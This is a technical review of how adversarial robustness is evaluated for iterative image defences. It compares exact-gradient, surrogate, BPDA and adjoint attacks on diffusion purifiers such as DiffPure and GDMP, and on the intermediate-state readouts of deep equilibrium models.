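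$$\nabla_x Q = \int e(z_N)\,\nabla_x p(z_0,\dots,z_N \mid x)\,dz_0 \cdots dz_N = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\nabla_x\, e(z_N(x,w))\big].$$

An attacker estimates the right-hand side by backpropagating through many random runs and averaging. An ordinary attack with EOT therefore already pushes the purifier towards harmful outputs, without a special loss.

The theorem proves less than Kassis and colleagues claim. The same equation holds for any smooth randomised step placed before a classifier. If a purifier ignored its input and returned a random photograph, both sides of the equation would be zero and the attack would achieve nothing. The attack changes only the input and leaves the purifier's weights fixed, although Kassis and colleagues describe it as modifying them. The equation counters the argument that attacks cannot reach the purifier, but it doesn't show how much accuracy they will remove.

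### Faults in earlier gradient code

Checkpointing makes exact gradients practical by storing only the state after each iteration and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. The recomputed steps must match the original ones, but Kassis and colleagues found that published code often failed to ensure this.

One fault comes from rounding. A common software library converts the purifier's starting time into its own number format, but the checkpointing code kept it as an ordinary number. The denoising network therefore received slightly different times in the forward and backward passes, and the differences accumulated. On a CIFAR-10 test image, the error grew to more than 90% of the gradient's size after about 30 steps, and at DiffPure's usual 100 steps it was as large as the gradient.

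Earlier attacks also averaged over only 10 to 20 random runs. Kassis and colleagues varied the number of runs, estimated the gradient for one image 20 times at each setting, and measured how much the estimates disagreed. The disagreement fell sharply up to about 64 runs and then levelled off. They use up to 128 runs, which their code processes in parallel.

Other faults affect purifiers with guidance, an extra term that keeps the purified image close to the input. GDMP, a guided diffusion purifier, computes this term at every step from the distance between the two images, so the input influences every step directly, as it does in an equilibrium model. Earlier code backpropagated only through the states and missed this influence. The guidance is also a gradient, so the attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software discards by default. *TARO* (2026) makes the same point about purifiers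 that run an optimisation inside the loop. On a test image, leaving out the guidance paths in GDMP produced an error far larger than the correct gradient.

If the guidance depends on random noise, the backward pass must also reuse the noise samples from the forward pass. DiffPure has no guidance and adds its noise to the state, so the noise drops out of the derivative and using new samples in the backward pass does little harm.

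Leaving guidance paths out of the gradient computation matters most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so no gradient reaches the image without those paths. Its designers reported 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the guidance gradients and measured 25.78%, even though they let the defence take a majority vote over 128 purifications.

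Evaluators still use shortcuts on these defences. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) attacks a shortened version of GDMP's loop because it considers the full gradient impossible to calculate, although Kassis and colleagues calculated it. *NADD* (2026) uses the adjoint method in experiments where it can't compute full gradients. The adjoint method may not save time. Du and colleagues' adjoint attack on DiffPure took 23 minutes per image, while their exact-gradient attack took 18. The adjoint attack left DiffPure with 91.67% accuracy on their sample.

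### Results for a single purification

With a randomised purifier, the predicted label can change from run to run, so robust accuracy depends on how many runs the tester counts. Most papers purify the final adversarial image once and record the label.

By this measure, Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure to 48.05% and GDMP to 19.53% on CIFAR-10, using ten attack steps with 128 random runs at each. An earlier attack that also used checkpointing had left DiffPure at 62.11%, and BPDA had left GDMP at 75.59%.

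The result for DiffPure is no lower than earlier ones. *ADBM* reports 45.83% under a full-gradient attack, and Du and colleagues measured 45.69% for a single purification. The groups used different test images and not always the same classifier, so a difference of two or three points is not surprising. The agreement is good evidence that a correct full gradient gives a reproducible result. It also suggests that the faults Kassis and colleagues found had not spoiled every earlier attack.

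### Results for repeated purification

Kassis and colleagues also report two measures based on purifying each image several times. In the worst-case measure, the attack succeeds if any purified copy is misclassified, which represents an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly, for instance to a spam filter. In the majority-vote measure, the defence returns the most common label across the purified copies, so the attacker has to get most of them misclassified.

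The table gives both as percentages. The CIFAR-10 results use ten purifications and a limit of 8/255, and the ImageNet results use eight purifications and a limit of 4/255. "Plain" means the ordinary classification loss with exact gradients. The DiffAttack and DiffHammer rows also use exact gradients, which Kassis and colleagues supplied.

| Defence | Attack | Worst case | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
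| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 32.81 | 72.27 |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | Plain | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | DiffAttack | 15.63 | 39.45 |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | DiffHammer | 10.16 | 38.28 |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 27.73 | 53.52 |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | Plain | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | DiffAttack | 3.91 | 14.45 |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | DiffHammer | 7.81 | 25.39 |
| DiffPure, ImageNet (DeiT-S) | Plain | 21.09 | 32.81 |
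| DiffPure, ImageNet (DeiT-S) | DiffAttack | 25.00 | 42.21 |

With majority voting, replacing BPDA with exact gradients lowered accuracy by 33 points on DiffPure and 37 on GDMP. However, an incorrect "exact" gradient can produce a weaker attack than BPDA. Wang and colleagues, who proposed DiffHammer, had reported worst-case accuracies of 36.91% and 31.05% for their full-gradient attack on the two defences, both higher than the BPDA figures in the table. Kassis and colleagues traced this to code that applied gradients meant for large denoising steps to states computed with small ones.

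The worst-case figures, such as the fall from 89.06% to 17.19% on DiffPure, combine the effect of the perturbation with the effect of many tries. A defence that labels an image correctly on 95% of runs has only a 60% chance of getting ten runs in a row right. The attack checks ten purifications at each of up to 100 steps, so the defence may have to be right a thousand times. Unattacked images would also lose some accuracy under this test, but Kassis and colleagues report clean accuracy for a single run only.

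Taking a majority vote over 128 purifications instead of ten raised accuracy from 39.45% to 47.72% on DiffPure and from 16.80% to 32.81% on GDMP, although the attacker also averaged over 128 runs. Du and colleagues instead found that accuracy fell from 45.69% with one purification to 42.75% with 50. Averaging favours whichever label most runs already give, so it improves accuracy on images that the defence usually classifies correctly and reduces it on those that it usually gets wrong.

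Kassis and colleagues also defeated the majority vote with smooth, large-scale changes to the image, which reduced every defence they tested to at most 3.13% accuracy. That attack limits visible difference rather than the change to each pixel value, so its results can't be compared with the figures in the table.

### Whether losses on intermediate states still help

Kang and colleagues reported that DiffAttack beat earlier attacks by about 24 points on DiffPure. They describe a way to backpropagate in segments, but Du and colleagues and Kassis and colleagues both report that DiffAttack used the adjoint method on DiffPure, as the earlier attack had. Some of the lead may therefore have come from the loss on the intermediate images. The lead nearly disappeared when Kassis and colleagues gave the plain attack exact gradients, with accuracy at 48.05% under that attack and 46.88% under DiffAttack.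 Du and colleagues re-evaluated DiffAttack's images with 50 purifications and found 61.57% accuracy, against 42.75% for their own attack, but the two attacks differ in both loss and gradient, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

The most direct test also comes from Kassis and colleagues, who ran both DiffAttack and the plain attack with exact gradients. They conclude that DiffAttack's extra loss is unnecessary and can be harmful, because the plain gradient already steers the purifier. Their majority-vote results are more mixed. DiffAttack tied with the plain attack on DiffPure, fooled the defence on six more images out of 256 on GDMP, and fooled it on 24 fewer on ImageNet. They treat the ImageNet result as refuting the small advantage on GDMP, but the two results come from different purifiers, classifiers and data sets. They also report no results for other weights on the extra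 loss, and the best weight may differ between ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

The test removes one of the two reasons for using such a loss. A shorter path to the image helps when the long path gives a bad gradient, but here the long path gave a good one. The other reason is that spoiling the intermediate images might help the attack find errors that the final loss alone would miss. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes the best direction for a very small step, while an attack takes 100 large steps across a curved loss.

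The results also don't count against every kind of intermediate target. DiffAttack's extra loss ignores the label, whereas the attacks on SOAP and on the votes in capsule networks pushed directly towards a wrong label. Neither attack had to compete with a good gradient through the full loop. A fair test of intermediate targets would add a label-based loss to an exact-gradient attack on a purifier whose intermediate images the classifier can classify, such as SOAP.

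DiffHammer concentrates on the vulnerable runs, on the view that these need a different gradient from the rest. It adds no loss on the intermediate states. Kassis and colleagues reply that a correct gradient can shift the whole distribution of runs, so there are no fixed groups. But even if the groups change during the attack, the runs' gradients can still point to different next steps.

The results fit DiffHammer's design better than they fit either argument. In the worst case, where the attacker has to fool only one run, DiffHammer failed on 26 images on DiffPure, compared with 44 for the plain attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such worst-case differences to random variation, but 18 images out of 256 is more than chance would usually produce. Under majority voting, where the attacker has to fool most runs, DiffHammer fooled only three more images than the plain attack on DiffPure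 and 22 fewer on GDMP. Correct gradients also cut its worst-case lead over the plain attack on DiffPure from 14 percentage points in the original paper to seven, and turned a lead of 3.5 points on GDMP into a deficit of less than one.

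## How many iterations a substitute needs: evidence from diffusion purification

Räber and colleagues favour attacking a shorter loop, while Du and colleagues favour full gradients. Diffusion purifiers are useful for comparing the two approaches because they often run for a hundred steps or more, and several groups have attacked the same purifiers through different numbers of steps.

### Removing the same noise in fewer steps

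A diffusion purifier begins by adding noise to the image. If $x_0$ is the input, with pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the image at noise level $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ rises. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure goes up to level 100 out of 1,000. The noise there has a standard deviation of about 41/255, five times the attacker's usual limit.

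The purifier then removes the noise with a network that estimates how much of $x_t$ is noise. Subtracting the estimate $\hat\varepsilon$ gives a guess at the clean image, $\hat x_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon)/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$. This guess is blurry when the noise is heavy, so the purifier does not stop there. It moves to a lower noise level $s$ by putting some of the noise back:

$$x_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_s-\sigma^2}\,\hat\varepsilon + \sigma w.$$

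Here $w$ is fresh noise. The DDPM sampler uses a positive $\sigma$, while the DDIM sampler sets $\sigma$ to zero, which makes the denoising deterministic.

In this formula, $s$ does not have to be the next level down. A purifier can go from level 100 to level 0 in 100 steps of one level or in 20 steps of five, and both remove the same amount of noise. A surrogate with 20 steps is therefore a coarser version of the whole process. If an attacker instead stopped DiffPure after its first 20 steps, the image would still be too noisy for the classifier.

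A coarse copy returns a somewhat different picture from the original, and the size of the difference depends on the sampler. *ADBM* reports that DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images fell from 93.50% with 100 DDIM steps to 91.80% with one. With the random sampler, it fell from 90.49% with 100 steps to 68.75% with five and 17.58% with one. In the formula above, the two samplers are identical when there is only one step, because $\sigma$ is zero at $s = 0$, so the random sampler in that experiment must handle large steps differently from the formula. It probably adds noise in proportion to the step size even at the end, as general-purpose solvers for random processes do, and so leaves noise in the final image.

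### Surrogates against DiffPure and GDMP

Lee and Kim could backpropagate through at most 20 denoising steps on a graphics card with 40 GB of memory, so they attacked a copy of DiffPure with fewer steps and tested the resulting images on the full defence. They used 200 PGD steps, averaged the gradient over 20 random runs at each step, and tested on 512 CIFAR-10 images. They also attacked a version of DiffPure with deterministic denoising, which takes only ten steps, so they could compute the gradient through the full loop. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

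| Defence | Steps in defence | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 100 | Surrogate, 4 steps | 62.93 |
| DiffPure | 100 | Surrogate, 10 steps | 50.12 |
| DiffPure | 100 | Surrogate, 20 steps | 46.84 |
| DiffPure | 100 | Adjoint method | 74.38 |
| Deterministic version | 10 | Surrogate, 4 steps | 36.41 |
| Deterministic version | 10 | Full-loop gradient | 35.96 |
| Deterministic version | 10 | Adjoint method | 70.47 |

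Even the four-step surrogate produced a stronger attack than the adjoint method. On DiffPure, increasing the surrogate's steps from four to ten lowered accuracy by 13 points, and increasing them to 20 lowered it by another three. On the deterministic version, four steps worked as well as all ten, within the variation between runs. The surrogate for DiffPure may need more steps because a coarse random sampler leaves noise in its output, so the attacker optimises against a classifier given noisy images. Lee and Kim did not test this explanation.

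GDMP, the guided purifier, runs four rounds, each of which adds noise up to level 36 and removes it in 36 steps. The surrogate kept all four rounds but took only six steps in each, for a total of 24 steps instead of 144. The attack using this surrogate lowered GDMP's accuracy to 24.06%, compared with 75.59% under BPDA.

The surrogate attack also showed that guidance makes GDMP less robust, contrary to earlier belief. GDMP's accuracy under this attack was 38.44% without guidance, 24.06% with guidance by squared pixel distance, and 6.88% with guidance by a measure of structural similarity. Under BPDA, all three versions scored between 74% and 76%, so a designer relying on BPDA would not have noticed that guidance made the defence much weaker.

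### Varying the steps in the attack and the defence

Lee and Kim then varied the number of denoising steps in three ways, using both DDPM and DDIM:

- They fixed the attack at five steps and varied the defence from one step to the maximum. Longer defences tended to be more robust.
- They gave the attack and the defence the same number of steps, from one to 20. Longer defences again tended to be more robust, and DDPM gained more than DDIM.
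- They fixed the defence at its maximum and varied the attack from one step to 20. Longer attacks were slightly stronger at noise level 100, but at level 200 adding steps sometimes made the attack weaker.

In the experiment with a fixed attack, lengthening the defence also widens the mismatch between the two, so the gain in measured robustness could come from the longer defence or the wider mismatch. The experiment with equal steps for attack and defence has no mismatch, but a longer loop may still have a worse gradient. Only the experiment with a fixed defence isolates the effect of attack depth. Its results slightly favour longer attacks at level 100 and give some support for shorter ones at level 200.

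*ADBM* extends the equal-step comparison to 100 steps, using full-loop gradients. With DDIM, robust accuracy stayed between 41.0% and 42.2% when the defence ran for one, two, five, ten or 100 steps. If gradients got much worse over 100 steps, the 100-step defence should have looked more robust than the shorter ones, but it did not. This is good evidence that a long chain of deterministic denoising steps leaves the gradient usable.

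With the random sampler, robust accuracy rose from 31.25% at five steps to 45.83% at 100, but accuracy on unattacked images rose too. Robust accuracy divided by accuracy on unattacked images rose only from 45% to 51%, so most of the apparent gain in robustness comes from the longer purifier returning cleaner images.

### When an attack through fewer rounds wins

The best evidence for shorter attacks comes from purifiers that repeat the whole purification process. Lee and Kim used noise level 100 and five denoising steps per round, and varied the number of rounds separately for the defence and the attack. When the defence had one or two rounds, the strongest attack used the same number. When it had three, an attack through two rounds was stronger than one through all three, and when it had five, an attack through three was stronger than one through all five.

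The three-round result is more informative because an attack through three rounds takes only 15 denoising steps, within the 20 that fitted in memory in the step experiments. An attack through all five rounds would take 25, so the five-round defence may never have been tested against an attack of equal length.

In both cases that Lee and Kim tried on ImageNet, the attack was stronger when it used the same number of rounds as the defence. A one-round defence kept 19.84% accuracy against a one-round attack and 26.84% against a two-round attack. A two-round defence kept 27.85% against a one-round attack and 25.00% against a two-round attack. Using one round too many weakened the attack by 7.00 percentage points, compared with 2.85 points for using one too few.

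It is easy to see why a shorter attack might do as well as a longer one. The two-pixel purifier described earlier needs only three of its ten iterations, because by then the gradient has the right signs. It is harder to see why a shorter attack should win. If the attacker had an exact gradient, averaged it over enough random runs and searched well, an attack on the defence itself could not lose to an attack on a copy. A win for the copy means that something went wrong with the longer attack. There are at least four possible reasons:

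- **The gradient vanishes or explodes over a long chain.** The constant robust accuracy with DDIM is evidence against this within one round. Nobody in these studies ran the same test over several rounds.
- **More rounds make the gradient more random.** Each round adds fresh noise, so 20 random runs may be enough to average the gradient through two rounds but not through three. An attacker could check by using more runs. *ADBM* reports that doubling the runs from 20 to 40 changed DiffPure's accuracy only from 45.83% to 45.64%, but DiffPure has a single round.
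- **The shorter attack is easier to optimise.** Its loss may have fewer bad local optima. None of these papers tested this, although doubling the number of PGD steps on DiffPure did not strengthen the full attack either.
- **The shorter attack won by chance.** The lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low. Repeating the comparison on new images would settle the matter.

Lee and Kim also attacked a DDPM defence through a DDIM copy, which omits the random noise that DDPM adds during denoising. If this noise were the main obstacle, attacking through the deterministic copy should have worked better than attacking through a DDPM copy. It worked slightly worse, leaving 46.68% accuracy compared with 44.77%. At noise level 200, the figures were 52.15% and 50.43%. These gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. The result is also evidence only against denoising noise as the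 main obstacle, because both copies still add random noise at the start of each round. That initial noise remains a plausible reason for the three-round result.

### What full gradients add

A full-loop attack on DiffPure directly measures what the surrogate misses. *ADBM* reports 45.83% accuracy under full gradients and compares this with 51.13% under the surrogate, a gap of 5.3 points. The comparison is fairly good because both figures appear to be for the same classifier, WideResNet-70-16. The lower surrogate figure of 46.84% is for the smaller WideResNet-28-10. Both attacks used 200 PGD steps of the same size, averaged over 20 random runs, and both tests used 512 randomly chosen images.

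However, the surrogate figure is identical to the one Lee and Kim published, so it seems to have been copied rather than measured in a new run. If the two groups used different images, the standard error of the gap is about three points, and the true difference could be close to zero. If they used the same images, the gap is several times larger than the variation between runs and is probably real.

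The table lists this comparison with others. All figures are robust accuracies in percent on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255.

| Defence and classifier | Surrogate | Full gradient | Source of full-gradient figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16 | 51.13 | 45.83 | *ADBM* |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-28-10 | 46.84 | 43.53 | Du and colleagues |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-28-10 | 46.84 | 48.05 | Kassis and colleagues |
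| DiffPure, WideResNet-70-16, majority of ten | 43.75 | 39.45 | Kassis and colleagues |
| GDMP, WideResNet-28-10 | 24.06 | 19.53 | Kassis and colleagues |
| Deterministic DiffPure | 36.41 | 35.96 | Lee and Kim |

Of the two full-gradient results for the smaller classifier, one is above the surrogate result and the other is below it. Du and colleagues used 100 PGD steps and 20 random runs, while Kassis and colleagues used ten steps and 128 runs, on half as many images. Labelling each attacked image after a single purification also adds noise. Du and colleagues repeated one attack three times on the same 60 images and measured 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%.

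Kassis and colleagues report that their full gradient beat the surrogate by 0.23 points on DiffPure. But they list the surrogate's result as 48.28%, which is the published mean of 46.84% plus one standard deviation. Compared with the mean, their attack was 1.2 points weaker. On GDMP, using the mean plus one standard deviation widens their lead from 4.5 points to 5.

They attribute the GDMP gap largely to the guidance gradients that earlier attacks left out, so it says little about the number of steps.

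Kassis and colleagues' majority-vote test is the cleanest comparison on DiffPure, since they ran both attacks on the same classifier. Full gradients lowered accuracy by another 4.3 points. They say this proves "unequivocally" that exact gradients are better, but the difference is 11 images out of 256, and they report no error bars. Two runs of the same randomised attack could differ by several images.

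An attacker who uses a surrogate with about a fifth of DiffPure's steps seems to lose between zero and five points compared with one who uses full gradients. With BPDA or the adjoint method, the loss is about 25 to 35 points. Full gradients are still somewhat stronger, but the surrogate is close enough to expose most of a defence's weakness.

Whether the remaining points are worth the computation depends on the evaluator. *ADBM* counts 400,000 runs of the denoising network per image for the full attack on DiffPure. The 20-step surrogate needs 80,000. The full attack also needs checkpointing, which roughly doubles its running time, so it takes about ten times as long. Kassis and colleagues reply that checkpointing already solves the memory problem, and that speed matters little to attackers because they can prepare their images in advance. Speed matters more to someone testing many defences.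 But the saved time is hard to turn into a stronger attack on DiffPure, because neither more random runs nor more PGD steps helped.

A surrogate works only if the attacker runs the coarse process both forward and backward, which the original DiffHammer code did not do. Kassis and colleagues measured the resulting error on one image and found that it was already about as large as the correct surrogate gradient when the backward steps were just twice as large as the forward ones.

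### A defence with eight rounds

The surrogate is much harder to trust on Lee and Kim's own defence. This defence purifies each CIFAR-10 image in eight rounds, four up to noise level 30, two up to level 50 and two up to level 125. It takes one denoising step per noise level, 470 in total, then repeats the whole procedure ten times and combines the results. Lee and Kim attacked it through six surrogates and reported the lowest of the six accuracies, which was 55.82% with WideResNet-28-10, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure with the same classifier.

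| Rounds in the surrogate, with denoising steps in brackets | Total steps | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Level 30 (5), 50 (5), 125 (5), 125 (5) | 20 | 56.80 |
| Level 30 (1), 50 (1), 125 (10) | 12 | 56.13 |
| Level 30 (1), 50 (1), 125 (5) | 7 | 55.82 |
| Level 125 (5), 125 (5) | 10 | 62.73 |
| Level 125 (10) | 10 | 60.16 |
| Level 125 (5) | 5 | 61.60 |

For this defence, including a round at every noise level matters more than the total number of steps. The three surrogates that do this performed about equally well, even though one has 20 steps and another has seven. Leaving out the rounds at levels 30 and 50 weakened the attack by four to seven points. Adding one step at each of these levels to the five-step surrogate lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, while doubling its steps at level 125 lowered accuracy by only 1.4.

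Accuracy under the best attack can be no higher than the reported 55.82%, and may be much lower. Every surrogate leaves out at least four of the defence's eight rounds, and the strongest has only 1.5% of its steps. The surrogate used against DiffPure had a fifth of DiffPure's steps and included its only round. Some of the defence's nine-point advantage over DiffPure could therefore come from a weaker attack.

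How Lee and Kim chose the schedule adds to this concern. They searched widely for the settings with the highest robust accuracy, and attacked long defences through surrogates. Such a search favours defences that are hard to attack through surrogates as much as those that are truly robust. They then used the seven-step type of surrogate, which had given the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, for the other data sets, where a different one might have been stronger. The defence kept 42.15% accuracy on ImageNet and 49.65% on SVHN.

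Other attacks on the eight-round defence do not tighten the bound. BPDA left 88.40% accuracy, AutoAttack 70.47% and the query-based Square attack 89.38%. Räber and colleagues attacked what appears to be a weaker version of the same defence, with only nine diffusion steps. Their attack started from 64 correctly classified images and took two days on two large graphics cards. It succeeded, but it provides little evidence about the full eight rounds.

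A full-gradient attack looks feasible, since Du and colleagues have already differentiated through a purifier with 1,500 steps, more than three times as many as this attack would involve. The main obstacle would be computing time, as they report that 100 PGD steps against that purifier or DiffPure can take several days.

Comparisons with this defence are uncertain until someone runs such an attack. *NADD* copies the defence's published figures and reports an ImageNet record of 44.23%, about two points higher. *NADD* measured its own result with AutoAttack, whereas the eight-round figure comes from 20 steps of PGD through a surrogate, so neither the gap nor the ranking is reliable.

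### Surrogates in recent evaluations

*NADD* backpropagates fully through its own purifier, which has fewer than 38 steps. Where it can't compute full gradients, it still uses the surrogate rather than the adjoint method.

Shorter purifiers may remove the need for surrogates. *MANI-Pure* (2025) uses only five denoising steps by default, few enough to backpropagate through directly. However, its PGD attack uses ten steps and averages over ten random runs, compared with 200 steps and 20 runs against DiffPure.

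Other evaluators have switched to full gradients or still use BPDA. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses BPDA because backpropagating through the denoising process takes too much computation. A coarse surrogate would be a natural alternative, since BPDA did so badly on image purifiers.

*AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses full gradients, but with AutoAttack. On a five-step version of DiffPure, *ADBM* reports 62.70% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD, both with full gradients and 20 random runs. Using AutoAttack instead of PGD therefore left accuracy about 20 points higher, roughly four times the largest estimate of how much the 20-step surrogate weakens an attack on DiffPure.

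## Which state the defence answers from: evidence from equilibrium models

A diffusion purifier passes only its last image to the classifier, so the attacks in the previous comparisons had the same target but used different numbers of iterations against it. An equilibrium model offers a choice of targets, because every state on the way to the fixed point has the same format as the last one and the readout can turn any of them into class scores. A designer can therefore have the model answer from a state reached long before the solver stops. Yang and colleagues found that an attack on one state can be very weak against another.

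### The usual gradient and what it leaves out

The simplest way for an equilibrium model to search for its fixed point, $z^* = f(z^*; x)$, is to apply its layer $f$ repeatedly. In practice these models usually use Broyden's method, a solver that compares earlier states to estimate how the layer responds to changes, and takes larger, better-aimed steps. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from the same group, starts the state at zero, runs Broyden's method for eight iterations and treats $z_8$ as the fixed point.

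Mansingh and colleagues note that equilibrium models did not resist attack in experiments, although researchers had expected them to because a fixed point can pull nearby states back towards itself. *Lyapunov-Stable Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023) proposes provable stability as a defence. Stability limits the effect of a change to the state, but an attacker changes the image, which moves the fixed point. The scalar loop with a factor of 0.9 is stable, yet its fixed point moves by ten times any change in $x$.

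To attack the model, one can differentiate both sides of the fixed-point equation. With $J$ and $D$ again standing for the layer's derivatives with respect to the state and the image, this gives

$$\frac{dz^*}{dx} = J\frac{dz^*}{dx} + D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dz^*}{dx} = (I-J)^{-1}D.$$

Inverting such a large matrix is impractical, so the attacker runs a second solver to find a vector $u$, called the adjoint, and multiplies it by $D$:

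$$u = J^\top u + \nabla_z L(z^*), \qquad \nabla_x L = D^\top u.$$

This is the gradient called "exact" in the literature on equilibrium models. It needs no stored intermediate states, because every term is evaluated at $z^*$. An attack that uses it would therefore be the same whatever path the solver took to the fixed point.

That isn't a defect if the solver has settled and the model answers from $z^*$, because the answer doesn't depend on the route either. The gradient is wrong for the deployed model if the solver stops before it settles or the answer comes from an earlier state.

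### A solver that never settled

Yang and colleagues report a case of the first kind. The solver in one of their adversarially trained models had not converged. The model's accuracy was 78.24% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 79.97% under PGD with the exact gradient, so the attack made the images slightly easier to classify.

PGD reduced accuracy to 37.07% when the gradients were computed by unrolling the layer for a few steps instead. The query-based Square attack reduced it to 5.95%. So adversarial images existed for nearly every photograph, and attacks using the exact gradient had found almost none of them. This is a very clear case of gradient masking. The unrolled gradient was also poor, since an attack with useful derivatives shouldn't leave accuracy 31 points higher than one that uses only the scores.

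A loop with a single number as its state shows how an exact gradient can help the defender. Let

$$z_{k+1} = -1.1\,z_k + x, \qquad z_0 = 0,$$

and let the model stop after eight plain iterations. The fixed point is $x/2.1$, so the formula gives a gradient of about +0.48. But this loop moves away from its fixed point, overshooting by more each time, and $z_8$ is actually $-0.54x$. If the loss rises with the state, the attacker should lower $x$, while the exact gradient tells the attacker to raise it. Differentiating all eight iterations would give the right sign.

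Adversarial training may encourage this failure. The training attack uses the same gradient, so it fails when the weights keep the solver from settling. This lowers the training loss just as real robustness would. A tester who then evaluates the model with the same attack will see excellent results.

### Two ways to get a gradient at an intermediate state

Yang and colleagues propose two estimates for the states on the way. The simultaneous adjoint does not wait for the forward solver to finish before starting on $u$. It keeps a running estimate $u_n$ beside each state $z_n$ and updates both together. For plain iteration, which is simpler than Broyden's method, the updates take the form

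$$z_{n+1} = f(z_n; x), \qquad u_{n+1} = J_n^\top u_n + \nabla_z L(z_n), \qquad u_0 = 0,$$

and the gradient estimate at state $n$ is $D_n^\top u_n$. Each iteration needs one extra product with the layer's derivatives, and the attacker need not store the earlier states.

These estimates are exact at every state for a linear loop with a fixed loss slope. For a nonlinear loop they are approximations, because $u_n$ mixes loss derivatives from several earlier states and multiplies the Jacobians in the opposite order from the chain rule. The order stops mattering near a fixed point, where all the Jacobians are the same, but an attacker wants the estimates for states that are not yet near one.

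The other method is a short unroll. The attacker takes a state $z_n$ from the solver, treats it as a constant, and applies the layer $K$ more times:

$$\tilde z_0 = z_n, \qquad \tilde z_{j+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\tilde z_j + \lambda f(\tilde z_j; x).$$

The attacker computes the loss on $\tilde z_K$ and gets the gradient by ordinary backpropagation through the $K$ steps. The parameter $\lambda$ controls the damping. At $\lambda = 1$ the attacker applies the layer unchanged, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ each step goes half as far. This is the phantom gradient discussed earlier, except that it can start from any state. With $K = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, it reduces to the layer's direct effect at $z_n$.

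Both methods give one gradient per state, so the attacker can use one of them or average several. In the follow-up, Yang and colleagues use only unrolled gradients because they found them consistently stronger than the simultaneous adjoint.

### Answering from an early or an averaged state

The same intermediate states also suggest a defence. In the early-state defence, the model answers from some $z_m$ with $m < N$. Yang and colleagues choose $m$ by attacking the model with standard PGD and picking the state that keeps the highest accuracy. The averaged-state defence instead feeds the readout a mean of the states,

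$$\bar z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} z_n.$$

Choosing the early state this way is risky. A state may keep high accuracy because it is robust, or because a perturbation computed for $z_N$ has little effect on it. The selection rule doesn't distinguish these cases, and it favours states to which the standard attack transfers poorly.

The two-number contraction used earlier, with $a_{k+1} = 3x$ and $b_{k+1} = x - 0.5\,a_k$, shows the problem. If both numbers start at zero, $b_1$ equals $x$, and $b$ equals $-0.5x$ from the second iteration onwards. The solver settles after two steps, and the exact gradient at the fixed point is correct. If the model answers from $b_1$ and the loss rises with $b$, an attacker following that gradient would lower $x$, which raises the final value of $b$ but lowers $b_1$ by twice as much. A tester would see the defence improve under attack, even though the solver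 works correctly.

With an averaged readout, whether the final-state attack works depends on how many states are averaged. Over the first two states of this loop, the mean of $b$ is $+0.25x$, so the attack still has the wrong sign. Over eight states, the mean is about $-0.31x$, and the attack works. The final-state gradient is therefore a better guide to an averaged readout when most of the averaged states have settled.

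An early readout also changes what counts as the full loop. If the model computes its label from $z_3$, its inference depth is three, and later solver steps don't affect the label. An attack on the final state then uses too many steps, whereas the usual mismatch is an attack that uses too few. A loop shortened to three solver steps is now the deployed classifier rather than a surrogate, so its gradient is the full-loop gradient.

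### How much the choice of readout matters

Yang and colleagues measured this by testing each attack on each readout. For a CIFAR-10 model trained with unrolled gradients, robust accuracy in percent was as follows.

| Readout | Attack on the final state | Attack on an intermediate state |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | 42.67 | 62.24 |
| Early state | 51.90 | 29.38 |

If we take the lower figure in each row, the early readout is 13 points less robust than the final one. It seems 9 points more robust under the final-state attack alone, but the intermediate attack more than removes that gain.

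The gap was larger for a model trained with the exact gradient, using 50 iterations each for the forward and backward solvers. Its early-readout accuracy fell from about 74% to 12.44% when the attack targeted an intermediate state instead of the final one. Using only the final-state attack would have overstated this readout's robustness by about 60 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues chose the intermediate attacks in the table for their effect on the early readout, so the 62.24% isn't the result of the best intermediate attack on the final readout. Another starting state or unroll length might have done much better there. The final-state attack was 20 points stronger on that readout, but this doesn't establish that intermediate attacks are a bad way to attack a model that answers from its final state.

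These results support attacking intermediate states in a narrower sense than the attack on SOAP did, which aimed to corrupt the intermediate states so that the final one would also be wrong. The intermediate attack works here because the defence takes its label from the intermediate state. The loss should therefore be placed on whichever state supplies the label, as advocates of full-loop gradients would also recommend.

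### How far to unroll

An attacker who knows the readout still has to choose where to start the unroll and how long to make it. Yang and colleagues found that the best attack against a readout from $z_3$ started at $z_1$ and unrolled for one step, and that longer unrolls weakened the attack.

One possible reason is overshoot. Each extra application of the layer moves the attacker's copy closer to the fixed point, so a long unroll from $z_1$ attacks a state the model never uses. In the two-number loop, one step from the start gives the right gradient for $b_1$, but two steps give it the wrong sign.

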